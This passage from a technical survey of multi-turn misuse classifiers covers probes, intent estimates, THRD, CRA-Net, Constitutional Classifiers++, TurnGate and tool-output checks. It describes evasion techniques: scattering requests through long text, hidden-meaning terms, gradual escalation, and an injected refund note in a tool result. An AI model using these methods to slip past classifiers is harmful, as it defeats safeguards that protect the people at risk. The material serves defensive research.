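where a is the activation vector after the model has processed the conversation up to that turn, and Δt is the step between the two measurements. The velocity shows how far the latest turn moved the model's internal representation, and in which direction. A gradual drift could show up this way even if no single message looks harmful. For the angry man, this would help only if the question about a place to stay moved the activations differently after his opening than after his twin's. SafeDream's recurrent network goes further by using activations from every turn so far.

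### What a probe depends on

A probe needs access to the assistant's internals. A company that uses another company's model through an ordinary interface receives only text, so it can use a probe only if the provider runs one.

A probe is also specific to one model. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) found that each model it studied had a different detection direction, although the probes reached ROC-AUCs of about 0.97 or more on data like their training data. After a model update, the developer therefore has to run the labeled conversations through the new version and retrain the probe. A guard that reads text can keep working when the assistant changes.

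The probe also has no more context than the assistant does. If the software drops the man's opening to save space, or replaces the early turns with a summary that omits it, the probe loses it too. It lacks any blocked messages the software removes from the history, and anything the man said about his former partner in another conversation. A classifier that reads text can use the stored transcript even when the assistant no longer has it.

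When a server reuses cached results for earlier turns, it does not recompute their activations, so the probe must save its own running values. Mean pooling needs the sum of the token scores and the number of tokens. Kramár and colleagues show that an attention probe also needs only a few running totals, so the computation per token does not grow with the conversation. A sliding average needs the highest value so far and the last few token scores.

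A probe that takes its maximum score over the whole conversation will keep flagging it after a single alarming message, because the maximum can never fall. Restarting the maximum at each turn avoids this, and the new tokens' activations can still reflect earlier messages.

Reviewers can learn more from a probe than from a recurrent state. A probe that scores every token before averaging can show which words raised the score (*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, 2026). But if the question about a place to stay scored high, the highlighted words would be an ordinary request for a hotel, and the reviewer would still need the transcript to find out why they raised the score.

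## Should the system keep an explicit estimate of what the user wants?

A reviewer who sees a high probe score on a question about a hotel still has to find out why the score is high. An intent estimate is a short record of the reason, with named fields that the system updates after each turn. The fields typically include the suspected goal, the probability that the user has it, the turns that support the suspicion and any requests the assistant has refused.

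After turn 9, the record might contain "finding a former partner who is avoiding him; 37%; turns 1, 3 and 5; no refusals" for the angry man and "finding a woman without her knowledge; 0.2%; turns 3 and 5; no refusals" for his harmless twin. A written summary could hold the same facts, but a summarizer may omit the hidden address, whereas a field such as "signs that somebody is avoiding the user" has to be filled in every time.

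The record can also separate a harmful goal from a harmful request. *TRACE* does this by grading the course of a conversation. One grade covers sensitive but credibly benign conversations. The next covers conversations that seem to be heading in a harmful direction, but where a helpful answer to the current turn would still do no harm. A higher grade covers disguised requests that can't be answered without producing harmful material. The man at turn 9 fits the second of these grades, so a system could watch him more closely without treating the question about a place to stay as forbidden.

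### Updating the odds

The simplest way to maintain the probability is Bayes' rule in the form of odds, which are the probability of a harmful aim divided by the probability of no such aim. After each message, the system multiplies the odds by a factor:

new odds = old odds × P(xₜ | harmful aim, earlier turns) / P(xₜ | no harmful aim, earlier turns)

A factor of 1.8 means that users with a harmful aim are 1.8 times as likely as other users to send this message at this point. A factor below 1 lowers the odds that the user has a harmful aim.

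Suppose the odds start at 1 to 1,000 and ten messages each have a factor of 1.8. Together they multiply the odds by 1.8¹⁰, or about 357, which raises the odds to 0.357 and the probability to 0.357/1.357, or about 26%, even though no single message is strong evidence. A designer can check the result by collecting conversations rated at about 26% and counting how many turn out to be harmful.

If the factors are correct, they also limit false alarms. Their product averages 1 over all harmless conversations, however long the conversations get. By Ville's inequality, the product therefore reaches 357 in at most one in 357 harmless conversations (0.28%), even if the system checks it after every turn.

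### Turns that repeat the same evidence

The limit no longer holds if the system counts the same evidence twice. People who ask about trains to a town often ask about a hotel there too, whatever their purpose. If each question alone has a factor of 1.8 but the second nearly always follows the first, the pair's combined factor is 1.8, not 3.24. If the ten messages above are five such pairs, the correct product is 1.8⁵, or about 19, and the probability is 1.9% instead of 26%.

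A crude correction is to raise every factor to a power α below 1. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) uses such an exponent in its model of a scammer who must guess whether the other person is a real victim or a decoy, although there it represents the scammer's skill at telling them apart. With α = 0.5, the ten messages count as five, which is correct in this case. But the same exponent would also weaken strong evidence that appears only once. For example, it would reduce the factor for the man's opening from 30 to 5.5.

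The better correction is to judge each message in light of the earlier ones, as the formula requires. The table does this for the two example conversations, using invented factors.

| User's message | Factor for the man | Factor for his twin |
|---|---|---|
| Turn 1, opening | 30 | 1 |
| Turn 3, location sharing | 4 | 1.5 |
| Turn 5, class timetables | 3 | 1.5 |
| Turn 7, trains | 1.5 | 1 |
| Turn 9, place to stay | 1.1 | 1 |
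| Probability after turn 9, starting from odds of 1 to 1,000 | 37% | 0.2% |

The question about a place to stay adds almost nothing, because the question about trains already implied a journey. The same words get different factors in the two conversations because the openings differ.

Good factors are hard to obtain. Estimating them from data takes many labeled harmful conversations, and a language model's guesses may be badly calibrated. The two systems below track named quantities and combine them with a formula or a trained network, but neither computes true odds.

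### THRD: three judgments and a score

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, describe a defense that needs no training. Language models follow written instructions to make three judgments:

- R, the risk of the current request, from 1 to 5;
- whether the conversation so far shows malicious intent, based on its form (such as role-play), the growing sensitivity of its topics and whether earlier turns are steps towards a harmful objective;
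- whether the assistant's last reply may help someone do harm, even if it complied with the policy.

The score for a turn is

F = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) · √(αH² + βA²)

H is a constant γ if the previous check found malicious intent in the history, and 0 otherwise. A works the same way for the last reply. The weight in front of the root is 1 when R = 1 and 0 when R = 5, so earlier turns affect the score most when the current request looks harmless. If the score has not fallen over three consecutive turns, the system adds a penalty δ. The assistant answers normally at scores up to 2.0, answers under safety instructions from 2.0 to 3.5, and refuses above 3.5. After one refusal, it refuses everything else in the conversation.

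With illustrative values of γ = 2 and α = β = 0.5, the question about a place to stay (R = 1) would score 2.4 if the check after turn 7 had found malicious intent, and the assistant would answer cautiously. The twin's question would score 1. The difference comes entirely from the history check, which rereads the full conversation at every turn, so the estimate depends on a model that may be affected by dilution. That check also looks for the structure of a jailbreak, which the man's conversation lacks.

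Ma and colleagues tested THRD on two small assistants. The table shows how often the automated attack X-Teaming succeeded on requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and how often the assistants refused harmless prompts from XSTest, many of which contain alarming words.

| Defense | Attack success, Qwen2.5-7B | Attack success, Llama-3-8B | Harmless prompts refused, Qwen2.5-7B | Harmless prompts refused, Llama-3-8B |
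|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 86.7% | 9.6% | 16.0% |
| ProAct | 63.5% | 47.4% | 19.7% | 16.8% |
| SAGE | 86.2% | 17.5% | 61.2% | 99.6% |
| THRD | 4.0% | 1.6% | 12.4% | 18.8% |

The researchers treated ProAct and SAGE as single-turn defenses and applied them separately at each turn. This may be unfair to ProAct, because *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025), which introduced it, describes an intent analyzer that considers the full conversation history. The analyzer stores no estimate and infers the user's intent again for each request.

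Removing parts of THRD gives a cleaner measure of what the history adds. On Llama-3-8B, the attack success rate rose from 1.6% to 26.1% without the history check and to 33.3% without both the history and reply checks. Removing the current-turn score raised it to 25.4%. But most of the evidence appeared early, with THRD first refusing at turn 2 in 55.8% of the attacks on Qwen and 61.8% of those on Llama, so the test provides little evidence about aims spread over forty turns. Ma and colleagues expect slower attacks to be harder to detect.

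The false-alarm figures come from XSTest, which consists of single prompts, so they don't measure how often the history check, the penalty and the permanent refusal would go wrong in harmless conversations. If each turn had a 1% chance of a false refusal, independently of the others, a third of harmless users would lose access to the assistant within 40 turns. The penalty also applies when scores stay level. A nurse whose questions about overdoses all score 3 would receive it on her third question, and any δ above 0.5 would then end the conversation. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that permanent refusal may be too conservative for a general-purpose assistant.

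The three judgments took about 15 seconds per turn with Qwen and 22 with Llama on one consumer graphics card. The history check took 63% of that time with Qwen and 78% with Llama.

### The conversational risk accumulation framework

The three measurements that feed CRA-Net, the small recurrent network from Mishra and colleagues, can also work as a readable record without the network. Their framework defines them as follows:

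- **Drift** is 1 minus the cosine similarity between a vector for the user's declared intent at the start and a vector for a summary of the conversation now.
- **Accumulated disclosure** covers what the assistant's replies have revealed about each person, organization or place. Each kind of fact has a weight from 0.05 (public) to 0.35 (restricted). The system adds up the weights of the revealed facts, multiplies the sum by the square of the share of listed facts revealed, and divides by the maximum possible weight.
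- **Softening refusals** is the downward slope of the refusal rate over the last six turns, based on keywords in the replies.

Squaring gives a nearly complete profile a much higher value than a few scattered facts. For example, if four listed facts about one person have weights of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.35, the value is 0.05 when the first two are revealed, 0.28 when the first three are revealed, and 1 when all four are revealed.

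After rescaling drift and softening to lie between 0 and 1, the default score is

0.35 × drift + 0.45 × disclosure + 0.20 × softening

and a warning appears at 0.45. Softening alone can therefore never trigger a warning, since it adds at most 0.20. In a simulated conversation where the user gradually wears down the assistant's refusals, the highest score was 0.17.

The main test used the pairs of eight-turn conversations described at the start, with 240 in each test set. A second version replaced the original wording with paraphrases to check whether the detectors had memorized phrases. Mishra and colleagues set each threshold to catch 90% of the harmful conversations in separate data.

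| Method | ROC-AUC, original wording | False-positive rate | ROC-AUC, paraphrased | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.598 | 66.7% | 0.569 | 72.5% |
| CRA-Net | 0.993 | 0.8% | 0.829 | 42.5% |
| CRA-Net, trained to ignore the type of threat | 0.919 | 29.2% | 0.919 | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini reading the transcript | 1.000 | 0% | 1.000 | 0% |

The readable score was barely better than guessing, partly because its variables do not measure what their names suggest. In the test on accumulating personal details, the harmless conversations were about famous people such as Marie Curie, and the harmful ones were about invented people. The famous names triggered the disclosure measure more often, so harmless conversations tended to rank as riskier than harmful ones, with a ROC-AUC of 0.159. Against real three-turn chats, the weighted sum scored 0.083, because ordinary users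 changed the subject more than attackers did. A reviewer who reads "high drift" in a record could easily mistake a conversation that changes subject for a dangerous one.

Thresholds also transferred poorly. In a version of the test with five types of threat, CRA-Net flagged 80% of 1,000 ordinary chats at the threshold set for 90% recall, and a variant trained to ignore the type of threat flagged all of them. Mishra and colleagues recommend setting the threshold on ordinary chats instead, and report that the variant then caught every harmful test conversation with no false alarms. This result needs checking, because the threshold rose from 0.476 to 0.492, and raising a threshold cannot increase recall from 90% to 100% on the same conversations. The 90% may be the target and not a measured value, but a difference of only 0.016 between flagging every ordinary chat and flagging none would be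 fragile in real traffic.

On attacks written by people, the threshold from synthetic data caught only 20.7%, despite CRA-Net's ROC-AUC of 0.919.

In the running example, only drift would separate the two conversations. The assistant refuses nothing and reveals nothing about the woman, so the other two variables barely change. Drift would probably be higher for the man, since train times are less related to an angry message about a former partner than to a planned visit. But drift would be just as high for someone who describes a painful breakup and then plans a holiday.

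### When the first guess is wrong

An early mistake can affect every later verdict. If the system multiplies the odds by 30 after an opening message when 3 would be right, the odds stay ten times too high until something corrects them. The error can also grow, because a language model that reads "suspected stalker, 37%" before judging the next message will probably find it more suspicious, and the system then multiplies the odds again. A designer can avoid this by having the model compare how well the message fits each possible goal without showing it the current probability.

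If the system keeps its estimate as odds, later evidence can undo a mistake, since a factor of 1/10 cancels an earlier factor of 10. A system that refuses permanently cannot recover this way. *Useless but Safe?* suggests a way to test for recovery, although it studies assistants, not classifiers. It compares conversations in which the user explains a harmless purpose with ones in which the user only pushes back or rephrases. The estimated odds of harmful intent should fall in the first group and stay about the same in the second. The fall should be small, because a harmful user can also claim a good purpose.

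The system can also decay old evidence, shrinking its effect on the log odds by a fixed proportion after each message. If 90% of the effect remains each time, the man's opening factor of 30 falls to about 9.3 after four more messages from him and 1.5 after twenty. Decay weakens correct suspicions as fast as wrong ones, so a user could wait until the opening no longer mattered. Mishra and colleagues suggest decay for old disclosures in very long conversations, but warn that a short memory may miss a person mentioned at turn 5 and again at turn 45.

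Storing the numbers of the supporting turns avoids this choice. A reviewer or a stronger model can then reread turns 1, 3 and 5 before anyone acts on the estimate. The framework's "decision certificate" lists how much each variable contributed to the score and briefly describes the trend. It omits the exact thresholds so that users cannot learn how to stay below them.

### Curiosity, fiction and professional work

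A novelist, a nurse and a poisoner may ask the same question about a drug. *Calling the Bluff* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence of how hard such cases are. Its system, BRACE, makes a chain of readable predictions about a dialogue: its topic, indicators in the text, severity and type of harm. The 32 indicators include signs of innocence, such as quoting somebody, rejecting an idea or asking hypothetically. BRACE reached an F1 of 0.934 on the type of harm, averaged over five categories.

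That score mostly measures whether BRACE recognizes the subject, because harmless dialogues in the data keep their category labels. On pairs of dialogues with the same last message but different contexts, BRACE almost never judged both correctly and often flagged the harmless one. The researchers also caution that its intermediate predictions do not faithfully show how it reaches its verdict.

The way people label the training data can make this worse. Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues*, trained a moderator on 2,177 attack dialogues. The annotators who marked each turn for malicious intent knew the attacker's objective from the start. An annotator who knows that the man intends to find his former partner will mark his question about trains as suspicious, though someone who didn't know this would not.

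The moderator, which adds a warning to the user's message, cut the average success rate of three attacks on GPT-4.1 from 83.3% to 40.7%. The moderator was not tested on harmless conversations, but GPT-4.1's accuracy on a set of exam questions fell from 91.3% to 87.2%, which may mean that some harmless questions also received warnings.

One option is to keep several hypotheses about what the user wants and give each a probability. The man who asks how location sharing works may want to track his former partner, or he may be afraid that she can see where he is. The second explanation becomes more likely if he then asks how to switch it off, and the first becomes more likely if he asks whether she would notice him turning it on. One version of the instructions for THRD's current-turn score uses a simple form of this idea. The model must write down a harmless and a harmful reading of each request,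 and choose a lower score unless the structure of the request supports the harmful reading.

The system can distinguish between hypotheses about what the user wants only when they predict different messages, and a novelist and a poisoner may type the same words. It can still record that both explanations remain plausible, and the assistant can ask about the purpose before it answers. Mishra and colleagues list a request for clarification first among their responses, before extra confirmations, a stricter model and ending the session.

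### Harms that nobody listed

A record with fixed fields can hold only the harms its designers thought of. BRACE has five categories of harm, and Kuo and colleagues use 37. The disclosure measure in the risk accumulation framework needs a list of facts for each kind of person or organization. When Mishra and colleagues trained CRA-Net on four types of threat and tested it on the fifth, the ROC-AUC averaged 0.628. The scores for harmful instructions split into pieces (0.339) and accumulating disclosures (0.418) were both worse than guessing.

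A free-text field for the suspected goal lets the model describe a danger that fits no category, but like a summary, it can contain invented or softened details. Quotations with turn numbers reduce that risk. In the data for BRACE, a language model had to return the exact words behind each indicator, and a program rejected quotations that did not match the dialogue. This check proves that the user wrote the words but not that they mean what the model claims.

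Adding a field is easy, but it will be empty for conversations already under way, and the system can fill it only by rereading their transcripts.

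## Should the classifier read the assistant's replies?

An intent estimate records what the user seems to want, but not whether the assistant provided it. Of the designs described so far, DeepContext encodes only the user's messages and Kim's templates delete the assistant's replies, while Hu and colleagues' detector reads both sides of the conversation.

### Four possible inputs

The table compares four possible inputs to the classifier for a check after turn 10 of the running example, when the assistant has answered the question about a place to stay. For illustration, the token counts assume 50 tokens per user message and 500 per reply.

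| Input | Turns included | Tokens | Differs between the man and his twin | Shows what help the user got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User turns only | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 250 | yes | no |
| Replies only | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 2,500 | no | yes |
| Latest exchange | 9 and 10 | 550 | no | for the last question only |
| All exchanges | 1 to 10 | 2,750 | yes | yes |

A classifier that reads only the replies cannot distinguish the two conversations, because the assistant answered the man and his twin in the same words. A real assistant might have mentioned the sister, but the classifier would still learn about the user only what the assistant happened to repeat. Reading only the latest exchange fails for the same reason as any other short window.

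The classifier sees the angry opening whether it reads only the user's messages or the full transcript. The opening makes up 20% of the user's messages but 1.8% of the full transcript, so including the assistant's replies dilutes it much more.

### What the replies add

The assistant's replies show whether the user got help. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) starts with conversations in which an AI agent completes a harmful goal that the user has split into harmless-looking requests. The paper adds 1,644 new versions of these conversations, each identical to its original until the assistant refuses instead of complying. At that point, a classifier that reads only the user's messages receives the same input in both versions, so it cannot tell compliance from refusal.

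*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) measures how much the reply helps a classifier predict whether an exchange was safe. Four fine-tuned classifiers had an area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) of 0.38 to 0.51 with the prompt alone and 0.65 to 0.71 with the reply added. The gain probably overstates the value of the reply, because the researchers trained these classifiers on prompts with replies and withheld the replies only in the test.

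Without further training, Llama Guard 3 had a precision of 5.2% on this task when it received only the prompt, so about 19 of every 20 exchanges it flagged were safe. However, Meta built it to judge whether a message breaks a policy, and a harmful prompt can still lead to a safe exchange if the assistant refuses.

Some attacks are visible mainly in the replies, like the Crescendo attacks that the GradSafe scanner failed to recognize.

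Replies can also show what a vague follow-up refers to, as when a user asks for "more detail on the third one" after the assistant has listed five methods.

The assistant's replies also include earlier refusals, which help a classifier distinguish a user who keeps trying after a refusal from one who rewords a question because the answer was poor.

### What the replies cost

Replies can cause false alarms as well as add to dilution. A careful refusal often repeats the request, as in "I can't help you find someone who has hidden her address from you." A classifier that reacts to alarming words may flag that sentence, even though the assistant was right to refuse. In a long transcript, the refusal stays in the input and can trigger the same false alarm at every later check.

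Pairing the reply with its prompt does not necessarily solve this. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which tests guard models in the languages and cultures of Southeast Asia, compared how the best-performing guard classified replies with and without their prompts. Including a harmful prompt made the guard more likely to call the reply harmful, whether or not it was, while safe prompts had little effect. A guard with this bias partly judges the prompt instead of the reply, and the replies it is most likely to misclassify as harmful are proper refusals.

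An alternative that uses fewer tokens is to read each reply once and keep only a label such as "answered", "partly answered" or "refused". In the example above, five labels would add a few tokens to the 250 from the user's messages, while the full replies would add 2,500. THRD's yes-or-no judgment of the last reply works in a similar way. The labels record refusals and whether the user got help, but the classifier can't tell from them what "the third one" refers to.

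### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic has run the most thorough test of reading the user's messages and the assistant's replies together. Its Constitutional Classifiers are trained on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules on what is allowed. The version described here covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It used one classifier for the user's input and another that read the assistant's output without the prompt.

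*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses in this arrangement. An attacker can scatter a harmful request through a long harmless text so that the input classifier does not recognize it. A prompt can also give harmless terms a hidden meaning, which the assistant then uses in its reply. An output classifier that reads only the reply must give the same verdict whether or not the terms have a hidden meaning.

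These evasions also make the assistant less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32.3% and 49% under two such methods. Cunningham and colleagues find this variation worrying because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce capability less.

Their solution was an exchange classifier, which judges the assistant's output together with the input that led to it. It first checks the prompt alone. As the assistant writes, it evaluates the new tokens in batches, each time with the full conversation as context. Prompt caching limits the computation needed for this repeated reading. Scattered fragments often become recognizable at this stage, because the assistant has to put them together to answer. The team used its input classifier, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 3.5, on whole exchanges without special training for the new role.

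#### The red-teaming result

Anthropic paid outside testers to find attacks that worked across eight target questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the separate classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The rate fell by more than half, from 0.0187 to 0.0089 per thousand attempts.

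The evidence for that reduction is weaker than the number of attempts suggests. At the old rate, 226,000 attempts would be expected to find about 4.2 vulnerabilities. If discoveries were independent, there would be about a one in five chance of finding two or fewer without an improvement. The times to discovery also suggest an improvement. Four attacks on the separate classifiers got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours of work, while the only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

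The two systems also differ in more than context. The old output classifier was a smaller model than Haiku, so the new system used a larger model to read replies, in addition to seeing the prompt. The systems protected different assistants, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues think the difference in assistants matters little, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier.

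#### Bringing the cost down

Running a Haiku-sized model over every reply increased the safeguards' compute use by 50%. The team first reduced this with a two-stage cascade, in which a model about a third the size of the main classifier screens every exchange and passes on roughly 10% of traffic for a closer look. The small model can raise many false alarms because its flags don't cause refusals on their own. The cascade, a newer main classifier and more efficient software together cut compute use by a factor of 5.4, with the newer classifier alone accounting for a factor of three.

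The final system replaces the small model with a linear probe on the activations of the assistant, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines their log-odds scores z:

z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Averaging the probe's score with a text classifier's helps because the two make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from red-teaming, the probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. The combination let fewer attacks through than either alone. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which is a reason not to let it refuse anything by itself.

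| System | Compute, relative to separate classifiers | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic puts the total overhead at about 1% of the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries, from the 0.38% published for the original classifiers. The drop is about 32% when compared with the team's reimplementation of the old design, which refused 0.073%. The final system refuses slightly more harmless queries than the plain exchange classifier.

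The last vulnerability rate is based on a single discovery in 198,000 attempts. The exchange classifier's rate would give 1.75 discoveries in that many attempts, so the table is better evidence that the lower-compute system is about as robust as the higher-compute one than that it is more robust. No tester in the program found an attack that got the final system to answer all eight questions. Experts outside the program did find such attacks on the two-stage cascade without a probe, using substantial effort and automated tools.

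These results concern one narrow field, where the harm is a detailed answer. They show that a classifier should read the prompt and reply together when an attacker controls how the assistant phrases its output. They provide much less evidence about the angry man's case, where the replies hide nothing.

### TurnGate and the turn that completes the harm

The exchange classifier looks for a reply that is harmful in its context. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, pursue a more precise target. Their monitor, TurnGate, looks for the first turn at which delivering the assistant's reply would give the user enough information to carry out a harmful aim. They call it the closure turn:

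t* = the smallest t for which Suff(xₜ, g) = 1

Here xₜ is the conversation so far, including the latest question and the reply that the user has not yet seen, and g is the harmful aim. Suff is 1 if xₜ contains enough information for a capable person to achieve g. If Suff is never 1, t* is infinite. Two conversations with identical questions can have different closure turns, because one assistant may give general advice while another gives the missing detail.

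At each turn, TurnGate either passes the reply or blocks it and ends the conversation. It doesn't know g and has to decide from the conversation alone.

#### Data and labels

Shen and colleagues built a collection of 16,000 conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity by generating 20 conversations from each of 400 harmful and 400 harmless requests. For the harmful ones, an automated attacker pursued the aim through questions that looked harmless, changing direction when the assistant refused. After each turn, a language model that knew the aim judged whether the information was enough to achieve it, and the first positive verdict set the label. A second model then checked that the information was enough at that turn but not one turn earlier.

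The harmless conversations use similar technical vocabulary but pursue a permitted goal. This makes them much harder to pass correctly than everyday chats.

The researchers trained TurnGate from Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, in two stages. They first fine-tuned it on individual turns labeled pass or block. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for passing replies before the closure turn and blocking at exactly that turn. The model was penalized for missed closures, blocks in harmless conversations and early blocks, with a smaller penalty for an early block close to the closure turn.

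#### Results

The test conversations came from requests that were not in the training set. GPT-5.2 appears twice in the table, once with the replies and once with only the user's messages.

| Monitor | Reads replies | Harmless conversations blocked | Harmful, blocked at the closure turn | Harmful, blocked earlier | Harmful, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | yes | 16.6% | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% |
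| GPT-5.2 | yes | 17.4% | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | no | 35.2% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | yes | 13.7% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 78.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | yes | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% |

Given the same input, TurnGate missed far fewer harmful conversations than GPT-5.2, with almost the same rate of false blocks. But it blocked about as many harmful conversations too early as at the right turn. Reinforcement learning reduced its misses from 37.9% to 17.7%, though about two thirds of that reduction came from blocking more conversations too early.

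The two GPT-5.2 rows do not show that reading replies helps. GPT-5.2 caught 58.8% of harmful conversations without the replies and 21.2% with them, although it also blocked twice as many harmless ones without them. The instructions also differed, since the version with replies asked whether the exchange produced harmful content, while the other asked whether the user's requests together suggested malicious intent. Shen and colleagues argue that a monitor without access to the replies must either block too much or miss too much, but they did not train a version of TurnGate without the replies, so its gain from reading them cannot be separated from its gain from training.

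The over-refusal rate of 16.6% would be unacceptable in an ordinary assistant. It should be lower on everyday traffic, because the researchers measured it on harmless conversations that resemble attacks, but they report no test on ordinary chats.

TurnGate also transferred only partly to new material. It missed 50.3% of harmful cybersecurity conversations after training on chemistry, compared with 20.8% after training on cybersecurity. A live attacker that could adapt to blocks had a success rate of 26% in the smallest test and just under 68% with five times as many attempts.

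The closure turn depends on what the user already knows. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a person who knows part of the answer needs less from the assistant. The angry man may already know the town or the timetable and need only the other, so the transcript isn't enough to label which reply completed his plan.

### Before, during or after the reply

A check before the reply can stop a request before any harmful text exists, and it saves the compute needed to write an answer. It can use the earlier replies but has to predict the next one, which matters most when the policy is about what the assistant reveals. For the angry man, almost any answer to his question about a place to stay would be an ordinary list of hotels, so waiting for it would not improve the classification. Designers can therefore check before the reply if they want to detect what the user plans, but they have good reason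 to wait if they want to stop dangerous information.

A check during the reply has to judge an unfinished text, and training labels usually describe the finished exchange. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless sentences and only one ends badly. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on the shared beginning, because its label is "harmful" in one case and "harmless" in the other. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting the training error at each token:

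wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ/τ)

Here zₜ is the probe's log-odds score averaged over the last 16 tokens, the sum runs over all scored tokens in the exchange, and τ is 1. A token with a score of 3 gets about 1,100 times the weight of one with a score of −4. The probe is therefore barely penalized for scoring the beginning of a harmful exchange as harmless, as long as it detects the harmful part later. In a harmless exchange, the same weights heavily penalize a confident false alarm, which is appropriate because one flag stops the reply.

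In their tests on recorded attacks, Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point, even if part of the harmful text came before the flag. They note that this may underestimate the attack success rate.

TurnGate avoids partial exposure by judging the finished reply before the user receives it. The user therefore sees nothing while the reply is being written, which takes ten seconds for a 500-token reply at 50 tokens per second. SentGuard shortens the wait by releasing the text one approved sentence at a time, but it has to judge incomplete replies.

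THRD evaluates each reply after delivery and uses the result at the next turn. Ma and colleagues justify the delay by arguing that one partly helpful reply rarely completes a violation but indicates where the conversation is heading. This approach suits gradual attacks, but it cannot help when a single reply is enough to complete a violation, or when the user gets the last missing piece and leaves.

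*Cognitive Firewall* (Guida, Shikhhamzayev and colleagues, 2026) combines these checks, using one model for three checks before the reply and one after it. The early checks cover the purpose of the request, any authority the user claims to have, and signs of escalation in the full transcript. The last check reads the finished reply to catch cases where the harmful pieces come together only in the answer. The system blocks the turn if any check flags it.

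On 50 attack conversations written by people, the system lowered the attack success rate from 74% to 14%, compared with 38% for Llama Guard 3 checking both inputs and outputs. It refused 8% of 120 harmless prompts, compared with 3% for Llama Guard 3. Each turn that reaches the assistant requires three or four calls to an eight-billion-parameter model, so the extra checks use much more compute than a probe.

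Checking more often does not guarantee that a monitor raises an alarm at the right time. Pramod and colleagues define a harm window, which opens when the assistant first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the user's overall goal. For split requests, the window has a median length of ten messages, which gives a monitor more time to raise an alarm than TurnGate's single closure turn. Monitors that judged the assistant's actions distinguished harmful from harmless conversations well, with an ROC-AUC of 0.95. But all 17 monitor configurations did poorly when a first alarm counted only if it fell inside the window.

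## Should the classifier read tool outputs?

An assistant that can use tools can look up a customer record, open a web page, run a command or send a payment. Each use adds two pieces of text to the transcript, the assistant's request to another program (the tool call) and what the program sends back (the tool result, or tool output). Neither the user nor the assistant wrote the result, and a single web page or file can be longer than everything they have said.

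An assistant may make dozens of calls between two messages from the user, so checks often run before each call instead of once per turn. Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, write such a check as

y = f(aₜ, Hₜ, u, T)

Here u is the user's request, aₜ is the assistant's proposed call, T is the set of tool descriptions, and Hₜ contains every earlier action and its result. The designer has to decide how much of Hₜ the classifier receives.

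### The case for and against

Some harm shows only in tool calls and their results. *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, points out that an agent can do something unsafe halfway through a task and still finish with a harmless reply, so a classifier that checks only the last turn misses it. According to *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026), a model may also refuse a request in its reply and still issue the forbidden tool call.

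Tool outputs can also cause harm. A web page or document may contain instructions meant for the assistant, an attack called indirect prompt injection. Even without an attacker, a tool may return wrong or outdated information that leads the assistant to take a harmful action.

One argument against including tool outputs is that long files dilute the rest of the input. Another is that an output may contain text addressed to the classifier. A document could claim, for example, that a reviewer has already approved a payment. If such a claim misled the assistant, it may also mislead the classifier, because both are language models.

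### One refund, four inputs

Suppose an online shop's assistant receives the message "Please refund my duplicate order to the card I paid with." It makes two tool calls and proposes a third.

1. It runs an identity check, which fails because the date of birth is wrong.
2. It looks up the customer's orders. The result lists orders 5516 and 5517, which are identical, and order 5518, which is different. It also contains a delivery note in which an outsider has written that refunds should go to a certain bank account.
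3. It proposes to refund order 5518 to that bank account.

The proposed refund has three faults: the customer has not proved who they are, the money would go to the wrong place, and the order being refunded is not the duplicate. The table shows which faults a classifier could find with each input. The token counts assume 60 tokens for the message, 40 for each call, 50 for the identity result and 3,000 for the order lookup.

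| Input | Failed identity check | Wrong bank account | Wrong order | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | visible | visible, together with the planted note | visible | 3,230 |
| Calls without results | hidden | visible | hidden | 180 |
| Calls and shortened results | visible if the short version gives the outcome | visible | visible if the short version describes each order | about 250 |
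| Everything, with each passage marked by origin and trust | visible | visible, with the note marked as an outsider's | visible | slightly over 3,230 |

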